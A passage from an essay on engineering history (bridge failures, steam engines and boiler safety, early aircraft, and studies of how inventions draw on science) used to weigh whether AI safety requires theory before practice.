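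The team disagreed about how far to trust these results. Hodgkinson wanted suspension chains to help hold up the tubes, and most engineers agreed, according to Grace's Guide. Stephenson nervously sided with Fairbairn, who thought the chains unnecessary, but kept the option of adding them until the bridge was finished. When a heavy train crossed at 35 miles an hour in March 1850, the tubes sagged by less than half an inch, according to *Engineering Wonders of the World*. The bridge carried trains without chains until a fire destroyed the tubes in 1970.

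The engineers needed both trials and theory. Euler's formula did not predict the failure of the plates, which the engineers discovered by testing models. The test results did not apply directly to a tube six times as large, so the engineers calculated how the forces involved would grow.

### Quebec, 1907

Sixty years later, engineers had much better theories and were using them to design much larger bridges. The Quebec Bridge was a cantilever bridge, in which steel arms extend from the piers towards each other. Its main span of 1,800 feet would have been the longest in the world. On 29 August 1907 the unfinished bridge collapsed and killed 75 workers.

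Three engineers investigated the collapse for a Royal Commission, and the *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) traced it to the lower chords near one pier, the long members along the bottom of the structure that the bridge's weight squeezed from end to end. Each chord consisted of four steel plates joined by a light lattice of bars, which was too weak to make the plates act as one solid column.

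The specifications allowed higher stresses than engineers had established in practice. The designers had also underestimated the bridge's weight. According to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse*, they had calculated it for a shorter span and did not revise it when the span grew. The true weight was 18 per cent higher. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, estimated that this raised the stresses by 7 per cent and decided to continue. The commission thought the error serious enough to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been sound.

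Engineers had clear warnings before the collapse. Over the last two weeks, the bend in one compression member grew from 19 millimetres to 57. The site inspector was convinced that the member had bent after installation, but Cooper and the bridge company had attributed earlier bends to damage during construction. Engineers Ireland recounts that Cooper ordered work to stop on the day of the collapse, too late to save the workers.

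Someone who favours theory can say that the designers got a basic quantity wrong and ignored what Euler had shown about slender columns. But the commission also found that nobody yet understood large steel columns well enough to design such a bridge economically. Euler's formula applies to a solid, perfectly straight column, but each chord was a complicated assembly with nearly 800 square inches of steel in its cross-section. The designers needed to test members like these but did not.

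The commission added that engineers could already build a safe bridge of this span if they used considerably more metal. Engineers can often make up for gaps in a theory by spending more on materials, but only if they know about them.

### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

The designers of the Quebec Bridge made errors that other engineers could recognise. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, is a harder case because its design followed accepted practice.

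Early suspension bridges often failed in wind. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied their failures in the mid-nineteenth century and added stiff trusses along the deck and diagonal cables to stop it from moving. These worked so well that engineers stopped worrying about the wind.

Meanwhile, theorists had developed deflection theory, a better account of how suspension bridges carry traffic. A loaded cable changes shape, and on a long bridge the tension in the cable strongly resists this change. The deck can therefore be much less stiff than engineers had believed necessary, which saved a great deal of steel. But the theory dealt with steady loads, and designers who used it treated wind as a constant sideways push.

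Leon Moisseiff, a leading user of the theory, designed Tacoma Narrows with an unusually slender deck. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* compares the bridge with the George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931. Tacoma's main span was 72 times as long as its deck was wide, more than twice the ratio in New York. The Tacoma deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the New York bridge.

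In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, the deck began twisting in a wind of 42 miles per hour and broke up. As a deck like this twists, it changes the airflow around it, and the air then pushes the deck in the direction it is already moving. If the deck gains more energy from the wind during each twist than it loses to friction, the twists grow larger. A steady wind can therefore destroy a bridge that would easily withstand a constant push from the same wind.

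The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge gives people who distrust theory a good argument. Roebling had no modern theory of aerodynamics, but the trusses and cables he adopted after studying failures would probably have saved the bridge. Later engineers concluded from theory that they could do without such precautions. Someone who favours theory can reply that they needed a more complete one. Both points seem right. After the collapse, engineers studied how wind affects long, slender bridges, and they went back to stiffening trusses for the replacement.

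### Designs stretched past their evidence

In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents and picked out a few famous bridge failures that seemed to share a history. In Brady's account, engineers first develop a type of bridge cautiously. It succeeds, so they make later versions longer, lighter or more slender. Some effect that hardly mattered in the early bridges grows until it brings one down. Sibly and Walker blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". They also thought engineers had forgotten why the design method worked and where it stopped working.

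| Bridge | Type | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties | Beams buckled sideways and twisted |
| Tay, 1879 | Iron truss | Wind was stronger than the design allowed for |
| Quebec, 1907 | Steel cantilever | Large compression members buckled |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Suspension | Wind set the deck twisting |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | Steel box girder | Thin plates buckled |

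The Dee Bridge is the clearest example of trusting a record of success. It was a Stephenson bridge on the same railway as the Britannia, and its span of nearly 100 feet was the longest of its type. Henry Petroski, in American Scientist (2004), quotes a historian's account of the government inspector, who disliked the design but virtually admitted to passing it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The failures of 1970 showed that the buckling of thin plates could still surprise engineers designing steel boxes, more than a century after Stephenson's team had encountered it.

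The Tay Bridge fits the pattern less well than the table suggests. None of its spans was longer than those engineers had built before, and its designer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for far too little wind. Sibly and Walker also started from bridges that fell. To know how dangerous it is to stretch a design, we would need to know how many stretched designs stood, as the Britannia Bridge did, and their study does not give that figure.

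The roughly thirty-year gaps between the failures attracted much attention, and Sibly and Walker suggested that a profession might take that long to forget. Petroski thought that cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from straight cables, were the most likely to fail around 2000. None did, though many vibrated and engineers fitted devices to damp the motion. Petroski instead counts as failures two footbridges, one in Paris and one in London, that swayed so much they closed within days of opening. Nobody died and both reopened, so he seems to have loosened his prediction to make it fit.

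The footbridges are still good evidence for the underlying explanation. Pedestrians push slightly from side to side as they walk, a force designers had safely ignored on stiffer bridges. When these two bridges began to sway, pedestrians fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. Before the Paris bridge opened, engineers tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat, but the test did not reveal the problem.

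### How far the theory reaches

Cathedrals strongly support the first premise of the wait-and-see argument, that practice usually comes before theory. Builders would have gained nothing by waiting for Galileo, and believing everything he wrote would have misled them about stone. They also built much larger structures without a theory, which counts against any claim that this is impossible.

But they succeeded because stone was stronger than their buildings required, a fact their rules did not include. A ship or an iron bridge enlarged in the same way would have become weaker with every increase in size. Engineers could use Galileo's argument to tell which other designs were safe to enlarge, once they understood that it applies where strength is the limit, but they could not tell this from a long record of success with one material.

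The theory of structures extends the range of safe design, but only as far as its assumptions hold. Engineers at Quebec assumed that columns would act as solid pieces, and engineers at Tacoma assumed that the wind would push steadily. Their calculations could not reveal kinds of failure that they had left out. Experiments sometimes could, as they did for Stephenson's team, so the history does not support replacing trials with theory.

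Neural networks also change as they get larger, as MiniMax learned with its new form of attention. The company could find this out by training the large model, because a disappointing model hurts nobody. Bridge builders could not rely on this method, and neither can people who have to use tests on today's AI systems to judge whether a much more capable one will be safe.

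## Steam engines and aircraft, built before their theories

Both sides of the argument about theory cite steam engines and aircraft. LeCun listed both among the inventions that came before the science explaining them, and he is right about the order. Some AI safety researchers reply that steam engines became too dangerous to run without theory, a claim that is mostly wrong. But engineers later used theories of heat and flight to attempt machines they had not reached by trial and error.

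### From Newcomen to Watt

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen developed a working engine for pumping water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed a piston into the vacuum. Every stroke cooled the cylinder, so much of the next steam went into reheating the metal. The wasted fuel hardly mattered at a coal mine, but the copper and tin mines of Cornwall had to bring their coal by sea from Wales.

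Engineers rated an engine by its duty, the pounds of water it could raise one foot per bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, describes how duty rose. John Smeaton built a small model engine, varied its parts one at a time, and in 1772 completed a full-sized engine with a duty of 9.45 million, almost double the earlier results. James Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, kept the cylinder hot by condensing the steam in another vessel. His engines reached 18 million and later 26 million.

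Watt relied on measurement as well as trial and error. While repairing a model Newcomen engine, he measured its steam use, found that each stroke took several times the cylinder's volume of steam, and traced the loss to the cold metal of the cylinder. He understood the cause of this particular fault before anyone had a general theory of how engines turn heat into work.

### The Cornish engine reports

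After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Cornish mine owners stopped paying him royalties and let their engines deteriorate. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report, compiled by Joel Lean, on the design, operation and duty of each engine. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure pumping engine in Cornwall and left it unpatented for others to copy.

Trevithick's engine let steam into the cylinder for only part of the stroke. A valve then closed, and the trapped steam kept pushing the piston as it expanded. If the valve closes a quarter of the way along, the engine uses a quarter of the steam needed for a full stroke. It still does (1 + ln 4)/4, or about 60 per cent, of the work, assuming the steam's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume and ignoring any resistance on the other side of the piston. Each pound of steam therefore does about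 2.4 times as much work. Watt had known about expansion, but low-pressure steam can expand only a little before its pressure is too low to be useful.

A bushel of good coal releases heat equivalent to about 900 million foot-pounds of work, so we can convert duty into a rough efficiency:

| Engine | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's heat turned into work |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen type, improved by Smeaton | 9.45 | 1% |
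| Watt, early | 18 | 2% |
| Watt, later | 26 | 3% |
| Best Cornish engines by 1844 | over 100 | 11% |

Ordinary engines improved too. In 1817 the mine owner John Taylor told a parliamentary committee that Cornish engines averaged about 20 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal, while the best high-pressure ones reached 43 to 45 million. By 1844, according to a treatise that Nuvolari quotes, the average was above 50 million. Some of the early gain probably came from repairing neglected engines, but the best Cornish engines did about four times as much work per bushel as Watt's had.

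Engineers achieved this without thermodynamics, by making small changes and comparing the published results. Investors were happy to share what they learned because they often owned parts of several mines. The mines hired engineers one job at a time, so engineers could use good results to advertise their skill. This system was much like the shared code and public benchmarks that Donoho credits for the speed of progress in AI.

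In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari finds that duty, the work an engine did per unit of coal, grew quickly until about 1846 and then ran into diminishing returns. But Cornish copper mining went into recession soon afterwards, and mines that are not expanding buy few new engines. The slowdown therefore doesn't show that trial and error had reached its limit or that engineers needed a theory to continue.

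### What engineers could not agree on

The lack of a theory made it harder for engineers elsewhere in Britain to learn from Cornwall's success. Most of them preferred Watt's low-pressure engine until at least the late 1840s. Nuvolari says this was partly because nobody could explain why high-pressure steam saved so much fuel. In 1839 Robert Armstrong, who defended the practice of Lancashire's engineers, dismissed the Cornish figures as gross exaggerations.

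Engineers could draw the wrong conclusion from experience. Partington's *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* reprints the evidence that Alexander Gallaway, a London engineer, gave to the 1817 committee. Gallaway said that everyone who worked a condensing engine knew it did the most work with steam at about three and a half pounds per square inch, since stronger steam only overloaded the condenser and air pump. That was probably good advice for an engine built to use weak steam, but it did not apply to one that let strong steam expand.

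Arthur Woolf, a leading Cornish engineer, began with a false law, under which steam at 40 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure could expand to 40 times its volume before falling to atmospheric pressure. The true figure is about four times, and his first large engine, at a London brewery, disappointed because he had made one of its cylinders far too small. Engineers were also confused about insulation. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes their use of it as fitful, although Watt had recognised its value by 1769.

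A bad theory could be worse than none. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, and he therefore rejected the Cornish reports as "surpassing the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". Taylor had reported engines at about that limit twenty-one years earlier, and the best engines soon more than doubled it, so anyone who trusted the theory over the measurements would have burned a lot of extra coal.

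### Carnot's limit

The French engineer Sadi Carnot also believed in caloric, but in 1824 he found a limit that still holds. He concluded that the most work any engine can get from a given amount of heat, whatever its design, depends only on the temperatures between which it works.

A modern version of his argument starts with an ideal engine that can run in either direction. It takes 100 units of heat from a furnace, does 25 units of work and releases 75 units of heat into a river. Run backwards, it uses 25 units of work to take 75 units of heat from the river and return 100 to the furnace. Suppose a rival engine gets 30 units of work from the same 100 units of heat and releases only 70. We could use 25 of those 30 units to drive the ideal engine backwards. The furnace would get all its heat back, and we would have 5 units of work left over, produced from the river's heat. The pair could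 run forever without fuel, so if that is impossible, the rival engine is impossible too.

Around 1850 William Thomson and Rudolf Clausius combined Carnot's result with the conservation of energy, which led to the modern formula:

efficiency ≤ 1 − Tc / Th

Th is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat, and Tc is the temperature at which it releases heat. Both are in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273).

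Steam at 5 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, roughly what Watt used, is at about 108°C, or 381 kelvins. If the condenser is at 40°C, or 313 kelvins, the limit on efficiency is 1 − 313/381, or 18 per cent. At 40 pounds, which was common in Cornwall, steam is at about 142°C, or 415 kelvins, and the limit rises to 25 per cent. High pressure helped because it meant a higher temperature, and expansion helped because the steam cooled by doing work instead of by heating cold metal.

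An engineer in 1844 who extended the trend in duty might have hoped for another fourfold improvement. That was impossible at these temperatures, because the best engines already turned about 11 per cent of the coal's heat into work and could never exceed 25 per cent, a duty of about 225 million. Nobody could have inferred that limit from the Cornish reports, since the engines were still well below it.

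Designers could also use Carnot's result to reject some ideas before building them. Inventors had proposed replacing water with alcohol or ether, which boil at lower temperatures. The maximum efficiency between two given temperatures is the same for every fluid, so a different fluid could help only by making a wider temperature range practical or by reducing losses. Carnot saw an advantage in air, which can get very hot without reaching the pressures of boiling water. At 250°C, steam in contact with water is at about 40 times atmospheric pressure.

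### Diesel's attempt to reach the limit

As a student in Munich in the 1870s, Rudolf Diesel learned about Carnot's limit and that steam engines turned only about 6 to 10 per cent of their fuel's heat into work. He decided to build an engine that came as close as possible to the limit. In 1893 he published a design for an engine that would compress air to 250 times atmospheric pressure, heating it to about 800°C, and then burn fuel so gradually that the temperature stayed constant. At that temperature, with surroundings at 20°C, Carnot's limit is 1 − 293/1,073, or 73 per cent.

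The design would not have worked, because compressing the air so much would have used nearly all the work the engine produced, and friction would have taken the rest. Diesel lowered the pressure, let the temperature rise during combustion, and spent about four years in a factory in Augsburg getting a prototype to run properly. In an official test in 1897, it turned 26 per cent of its fuel's heat into work, far more than a steam engine of the time.

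Diesel's success required both theory and experiment. The theory gave him a reason to attempt very high compression, while most engine builders were improving the designs they already had. It did not account for friction or explain how to inject fuel into hot compressed air, so he had to solve those problems by experiment.

### The steam analogy in AI safety

Carnot's limit is about fuel, but AI safety researchers have used steam engines to make a claim about safety. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares today's AI with the steam engines of the early nineteenth century, which engineers had improved by tinkering. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steamboat at Norwich, and Parliament appointed a committee to investigate. Hoogland says the committee made practical recommendations and also asked for research into theory, which thermodynamics later supplied. Pepin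 Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, write more directly that as pressures and temperatures rose, "a deeper theoretical understanding of thermodynamics became necessary to ensure safety".

The explosion and the inquiry both happened. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, reports eleven deaths and attributes the explosion to a badly built boiler and a person who insisted on adding weight to the safety valve. According to the evidence in Partington's book, the boiler was a wrought-iron cylinder, but someone had replaced one end with cast iron, which shatters when it fails.

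More than twenty witnesses appeared before the committee, and they disagreed about what to do. Most preferred wrought iron, which tends to tear instead of breaking into fragments. Woolf and several others from Cornwall preferred cast iron because they could make it thicker and without riveted joints. Taylor described a boiler that passed a cold-water test at 100 pounds per square inch, then cracked with steam at less than 20 because the heat had expanded the iron unevenly. At a London sugar refinery, part of an exploded boiler was less than an eighth of an inch thick. In another case, a man sat on the safety valve to get a faster start.

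The committee concluded that the means of preventing such accidents were "simple and easy". It wanted passenger steamboats to have boilers of wrought iron or copper, inspected by an engineer, with two safety valves, one of them out of the crew's reach. The valves should open at no more than a third of the pressure at which the inspector had tested the boiler, and no more than a sixth of its calculated strength. A boiler tested at 120 pounds and calculated to withstand 240 could work at up to 40. In its report, the committee did not ask for research into gases, heat or the theory of engines.

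Parliament didn't adopt even these simple measures. The day after the committee's chairman introduced a bill, the House of Commons postponed it for three months, and it never became law. Britain passed a law on the safety of passenger steamships in 1851.

### Why fewer boilers killed people

Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, gives the recorded explosions in Britain:

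| Decade | 1800s | 1810s | 1820s | 1830s | 1840s | 1850s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 2 | 12 | 13 | 42 | 104 | 248 | 483 |
| Deaths | 3 | 52 | 28 | 77 | 209 | 486 | 710 |

The early figures are almost certainly too low, and people were using many more boilers by the 1860s. Even so, from about 1840 deaths rose faster than the power of the country's stationary engines. Deaths kept rising for nearly twenty years after Thomson and Clausius established thermodynamics, then fell from about 1870, even though the number of boilers was growing quickly.

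Bartrip finds the fall hard to explain but suggests several causes. Boiler makers strengthened the flat ends with long bolts and plates, replaced wrought iron with stronger mild steel, and began drilling and riveting by machine. Private associations inspected boilers, and a law of 1880 made employers liable for more injuries at work. Doctors may also have saved more of the injured. He does not mention thermodynamics.

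It is hard to credit even inspection with much of the improvement. The engineer William Fairbairn helped found an inspection association in Manchester in the 1850s, and inspected boilers had a good safety record. But in 1870 independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of the country's 100,000 or more boilers, and the owners who paid for inspection may have been more careful than the rest.

Some of the knowledge that made boilers safer was theoretical, but it was mostly about metal. In a cylinder of diameter D with walls of thickness t, steam at pressure p causes a stress around the wall of

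pD / 2t

The Norwich boiler was 50 inches across and designed for a pressure of 40 pounds per square inch. If its plates were a quarter of an inch thick, the stress was 4,000 pounds per square inch, less than a tenth of what good wrought iron can bear. Halving the diameter halves the stress, which is why several witnesses recommended narrow boilers. This calculation does not apply to flat ends, which bend outwards and need to be much stronger.

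Steamboats in the United States were even more dangerous. *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports* puts the death toll by 1838 at more than 2,000. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes an 1817 Philadelphia inquiry that could not determine why boilers exploded but still recommended two safety valves and regular tests. In the 1830s the federal government paid the city's Franklin Institute to investigate further. Its researchers rejected a popular theory that water on red-hot plates turned into explosive gas, and they measured how iron weakens as it gets hotter. This research into causes gave inspectors a better idea of what to look for.

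Engineers later used thermodynamics for safety, for example to calculate how much steam a valve must release and how much energy a boiler's hot water stores. But the main problem was to stop metal from failing. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) says that progress was largely empirical for decades, as designers and operators learned from accidents. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Massachusetts killed 58 people, after a crack had grown unseen where two plates overlapped. The state then adopted detailed rules for boilers, and American mechanical engineers published a national code in 1915.

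The analogy therefore needs changing, because steam boilers became much safer through better materials, tests and rules, with help from the theory of stress and only a little from thermodynamics. The history still supports the more modest claim that people who do not know how a machine fails will discover some of its failures through fatal accidents. It also counts against relying on experience alone, since most owners did not have their boilers inspected even after hundreds of explosions.

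Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give nuclear power as a better example. Before anyone built a reactor, physicists had worked out the conditions for a chain reaction and knew that a small share of the neutrons appears after a delay, which gives operators time to control the reaction. Learning this by trial and error with piles of uranium would have been very dangerous.

### The Wright brothers' measurements

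Aircraft designers had a partial theory from the start. By the 1890s they knew that the lift on a wing grows with its area and with the square of its speed, and they wrote this as

lift = k × S × V² × C

S is the wing's area in square feet, V is its speed through the air in miles per hour, and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had published a table of values for C. The constant k describes how hard moving air pushes on a surface. Most people used 0.005 for k, a figure associated with Smeaton, who had studied windmills as well as steam engines.

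In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider in North Carolina and got only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Using measurements from their gliders, they reduced k to about 0.0033. For a wing of 300 square feet at 20 miles per hour, with C equal to 0.5, the calculated lift is 300 pounds with the old value of k and 198 with the new one. To lift 300 pounds, the glider would have to fly at nearly 25 miles per hour.

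That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, a wooden box 6 feet long with a fan at one end, and tested 100 to 200 miniature wings. Their balance compared the lift on each wing with the push of the same wind on flat plates, so they could measure C without knowing k. They found that Lilienthal's table was roughly right for his own wing shape but did not apply to theirs, and that long, narrow wings gave more lift for the same drag. Their 1902 glider had wings about six times as long as they were wide, compared with about three times in 1901, and it performed much as they had predicted.

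The Wright brothers also reasoned that a propeller is a wing moving in a circle, and used their wind tunnel results to design efficient propellers. Learning to control an aircraft, which they did largely by practising in gliders, was at least as important as getting the lift right. They made their first powered flights in December 1903.

The Wright brothers relied on some theory, even though they could not explain why a curved wing produces lift. They knew from the lift equation which quantities to measure, and they could work out that one number in it was wrong. Someone who only built one glider after another would have had much more trouble finding the error, because the lift is too low whether the fault is in the constant or in the wing.

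### What theory added to flight

Martin Kutta in 1902 and Nikolai Joukowski in 1906 explained lift through circulation, a measure of how strongly the air tends to flow around a wing in addition to moving past it. Air moves faster above the wing than below it, and the pressure above is lower. The lift on each metre of a long wing equals the density of the air times the speed of flight times the circulation.

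By 1918 Ludwig Prandtl and his colleagues in Germany had extended the theory to wings with ends. Air spills around the tips from the high pressure below to the low pressure above, and the energy in the resulting swirls comes from the aircraft. For a well-shaped single wing, the extra drag is

C² / πA

in the same kind of units as C, where A is the wing's length divided by its average width. With C at 0.5, the drag is 0.027 when A is 3 and 0.013 when A is 6. This explains the advantage of narrow wings that the Wrights had measured, and designers could now calculate it for a wing nobody had tested.

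Theory was most useful at speeds that no aircraft had reached. In 1935, the German engineer Adolf Busemann proposed sweeping the wings back for supersonic flight. The part of the airflow that runs along a swept wing has little effect on the pressure over it, so the wing behaves as if it were flying more slowly. If an aircraft flies at 90 per cent of the speed of sound with its wings swept back by 35 degrees, the airflow perpendicular to the leading edge is at 0.9 × cos 35°, or 74 per cent of the speed of sound. German wind-tunnel tests soon confirmed the advantage near the speed of sound, and swept wings became common on fast jets after the Second World War. Propeller aircraft were too slow to benefit much, so designers who worked by improving one aircraft after another had little reason to try the idea.

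### What the order of events shows

Like vaccination and cathedrals, steam engines and aircraft came before their theories, which supports the first premise of the wait-and-see argument. But the later theories guided new designs as well as explaining existing machines. Diesel aimed for compression far beyond normal practice, and Busemann proposed a wing for speeds that aircraft had not reached, because each could calculate what might happen under those conditions. Both ideas still needed trials. A long record of improvement gives engineers good reason to try the next small change, but it helps much less in choosing a large one or finding out how much improvement is left.

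The theory of heat didn't arrive when engineers needed it either. Carnot published 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and most engineers ignored him for another two decades. He made his progress by asking a question that nobody needed to answer to build the next pump.

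## How often inventions draw on science

The histories of medicine, bridges and engines show how a theory can help, but not how often engineers need one, because either side can choose cases that suit it. LeCun listed inventions that came before their theories, such as the telescope and the steam engine. A critic could answer with the nuclear reactor, the laser and the transistor, which physicists developed from existing theories.

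Radio can be cited as evidence for either side, depending on which theory is meant. LeCun counted it as an example of practice preceding theory, because engineers built it before Claude Shannon published information theory in 1948. But James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves in the 1860s from his theory of electromagnetism, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in the 1880s to test it, years before Guglielmo Marconi used them to send messages.

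Famous cases are a biased sample, since people remember dramatic failures and brilliant predictions better than ordinary improvements. A fairer method is to count how many of a large set of inventions relied on science. Researchers have tried this since the 1960s, and their early results seemed to contradict each other.

### Project Hindsight

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and wanted to know what it had gained. Teams of engineers and scientists examined 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. In each one they looked for knowledge that the designers of the previous system had not used. They traced each idea to its originator by asking the new system's designers where it had come from, then interviewing that source, and so on.

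The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) reports that the teams traced 710 "events", each a new idea and the work of testing it. They spent about three months on each system and estimated that they had found between a third and a half of the events. In a 1967 summary in *Science*, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, classified 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two events, came from undirected research, which scientists do to expand knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

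These figures support the premise that theory contributes little to improvement. The project also supports LeCun's expectation that practical need leads people to the knowledge they lack. More than 85 per cent of the technological events happened after engineers working on an application had defined the problem. Managers started at least three projects, including the LANCE missile, after mistaken assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed. Engineers had extrapolated too optimistically from experience, then did the missing research as they went along. About 41 per cent of LANCE's events came after development had begun.

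But the method left out most older theory. The teams compared each system with its predecessor and didn't count anything that both had used. Designers needed Newton's laws for both the Minuteman I and Minuteman II missiles, so those laws weren't counted. Someone who compared this year's language models with last year's would likewise find no contribution from calculus, which both use.

Sherwin and Isenson wrote that undirected science seems to enter technology mainly as well-established general theory, or through handbooks, textbooks and university courses, and that their results did not call into question its value over 50 years or more. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering gave Kepler's and Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations as examples of what engineers had learned as students. It also doubted that people who wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could have invented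 the transistor without knowing the theory of electrons in solids. Counting events gives the transistor the same weight as a small improvement to a fuse.

### TRACES and the twenty-year window

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, responded with its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a solid.

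The investigators went back as far as the 1850s. They traced the history of ferrites from research on crystals in 1895 to the computers of the early 1950s. About 70 per cent of their events were "non-mission" research, meaning research to understand something without particular regard for its use. Another 20 per cent were research for a specific application, and 10 per cent were development.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
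|---|---|---|
| Inventions studied | 20 military systems | 5 mostly civilian innovations |
| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| What investigators looked for | Knowledge new since the previous system | All key research leading to the innovation |
| Share from undirected or non-mission research | 0.3% | About 70% |

Much of the disagreement between Hindsight and TRACES comes from how far back their investigators looked. In TRACES, non-mission research peaked between 20 and 30 years before an innovation, and about 70 per cent of it was complete 20 years before. Hindsight's investigators looked back about 20 years at most, so they would have missed that 70 per cent.

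We can estimate the effect by applying a 20-year window to the TRACES figures. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission research, and 30 per cent of those, or 21, fell within the last 20 years. Another 20 were research for a specific application, of which 62 per cent, or about 12, fell within the window. If all 10 development events also fell within the window, non-mission research accounts for 21 of the 43 events in it, or about half.

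The shorter window therefore cuts the share from 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is still far above Hindsight's 0.3 per cent. Other differences must explain the rest of the gap. Hindsight's investigators mostly studied improved versions of existing weapons, while the TRACES investigators studied new products. The two studies also classified research differently. Hindsight could count a physicist's work as directed because it belonged to a larger military programme, while the TRACES teams might have called the same work non-mission because the physicist did it out of curiosity. Each TRACES team classified its own events, without detailed common rules.

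Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit an objective analysis. Five successful innovations are a small sample, and the Foundation had an interest in the result. But so did the Department of Defense, whose own investigators concluded that the defence sector had paid for 95 per cent of the events.

In most of the systems Hindsight studied, events became rarer towards the start of the window. This gives Hindsight's defenders weak evidence that looking further back would have added little, because a second group of events could lie before the window, where TRACES found that events were most common.

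Each result could be right about a different kind of invention. Engineers improving an established system seem to rely mainly on recent, targeted work, while a new kind of product depends more on research done without that product in mind. Most progress in deep learning more closely resembles the upgrades Hindsight studied, because each team starts from a working model.

### Following citations from patents to papers

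Later researchers avoided hand-picking inventions by using patents, which must cite the earlier work they build on. *The Dual Frontier* (2017), a study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones described in Kellogg Insight, mapped the citations among 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research papers.

They measured the shortest chain of citations from each patent to a paper. A patent that cites a paper directly has a distance of 1. If a patent cites no papers but cites another patent that does, its distance is 2. They also measured the distance from each paper to a patent. A paper has a distance of 1 if a patent cites it, and 2 if no patent cites it but one cites a later paper that does.

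Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 61 per cent of patents link back to a paper, and that 80 per cent of papers with at least one citation link forward to a patent. These links were typically two to four citations long. Patents in molecular biology and artificial intelligence tended to be close to research papers, while those for simple mechanical goods, such as chairs, were much further away or had no link. Computer science papers were usually closer to patents than mathematics papers were.

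The 61 per cent figure includes long chains of citations, which are easy to find. Suppose that only one patent in a hundred cites a paper, and that every patent cites ten earlier ones at random. Each patent then has 10 others one step away and 100 two steps away, so 111 patents, including itself, could provide a link to a paper. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^111, or about 33 per cent. The other 67 per cent of patents would count as linked to science, although only one in a hundred cites a paper directly. Real citations are not random, and many more than one patent in a hundred cites a paper, but a link four steps long is still poor evidence that an inventor needed the research at the other end.

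Poege (2019), in *Science quality and the value of inventions*, found that patents that build directly on science are worth more when they cite better papers, measured by how often other scientists cite those papers. Krieger (2024), in *Standing on the shoulders of science*, updated the work on citation distance to estimate what science is worth to companies. Patents closer to science were more valuable than others in the same technology, judging by the stock market's response.

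Neither study establishes that the science caused the extra value. A company with excellent engineers and plenty of money may both read more papers and produce better inventions. Comparing patents within the same technology removes some of this problem, but neither study was an experiment that gave some inventors access to science and withheld it from others.

### Citations and causal theory

Even a perfect count of citations to papers would not show how often inventors used causal theory, because a paper may contain a theory, a table of measurements or a technique that happened to work. If one Victorian inventor had cited Farr's report on cholera and another had cited Snow's, their patents would count as equally close to science, although Farr was wrong about the cause.

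Artificial intelligence researchers publish most of their engineering as papers. The skip connection, for example, first appeared in a research paper that supported it mainly with test scores. A patent that cites this paper is one step from science by Ahmadpoor and Jones's measure, but its inventor may only have borrowed a technique. The short distances between patents and papers in this field therefore show that inventors use published research, but are little evidence of whether they relied on theory.

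Citations also leave out theory that everyone already knows. An engineer who calculates the stress in a beam has no reason to cite Navier, just as Hindsight's engineers did not trace their work back to Newton. The 61 per cent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of inventions that depend on causal theory.

Patent citations also serve legal purposes, such as helping to define what is new about an invention, and lawyers or patent examiners may add papers that the inventor never read. Many inventions are never patented. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, questions how heavily researchers depend on patents as evidence. It notes that patents were used in 11 of the 15 articles most relevant to innovation that *Management Science* had published since 2010.

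### When the parts of a design interact

Asking which inventors benefit from science may be more useful than asking how many do. In *Science as a map in technological search*, Fleming and Sorenson (2004) treat invention as a search through combinations of components and argue that science helps most when the components strongly affect one another.

Suppose an engine scores 5 for efficiency. Stronger steam alone lowers the score to 4, and so does a valve that closes early, but together they raise it to 9. An engineer who tries one change at a time will reject both and stay at 5. Cornish engineers faced a similar problem, because stronger steam saved a lot of fuel only if the engine let it expand.

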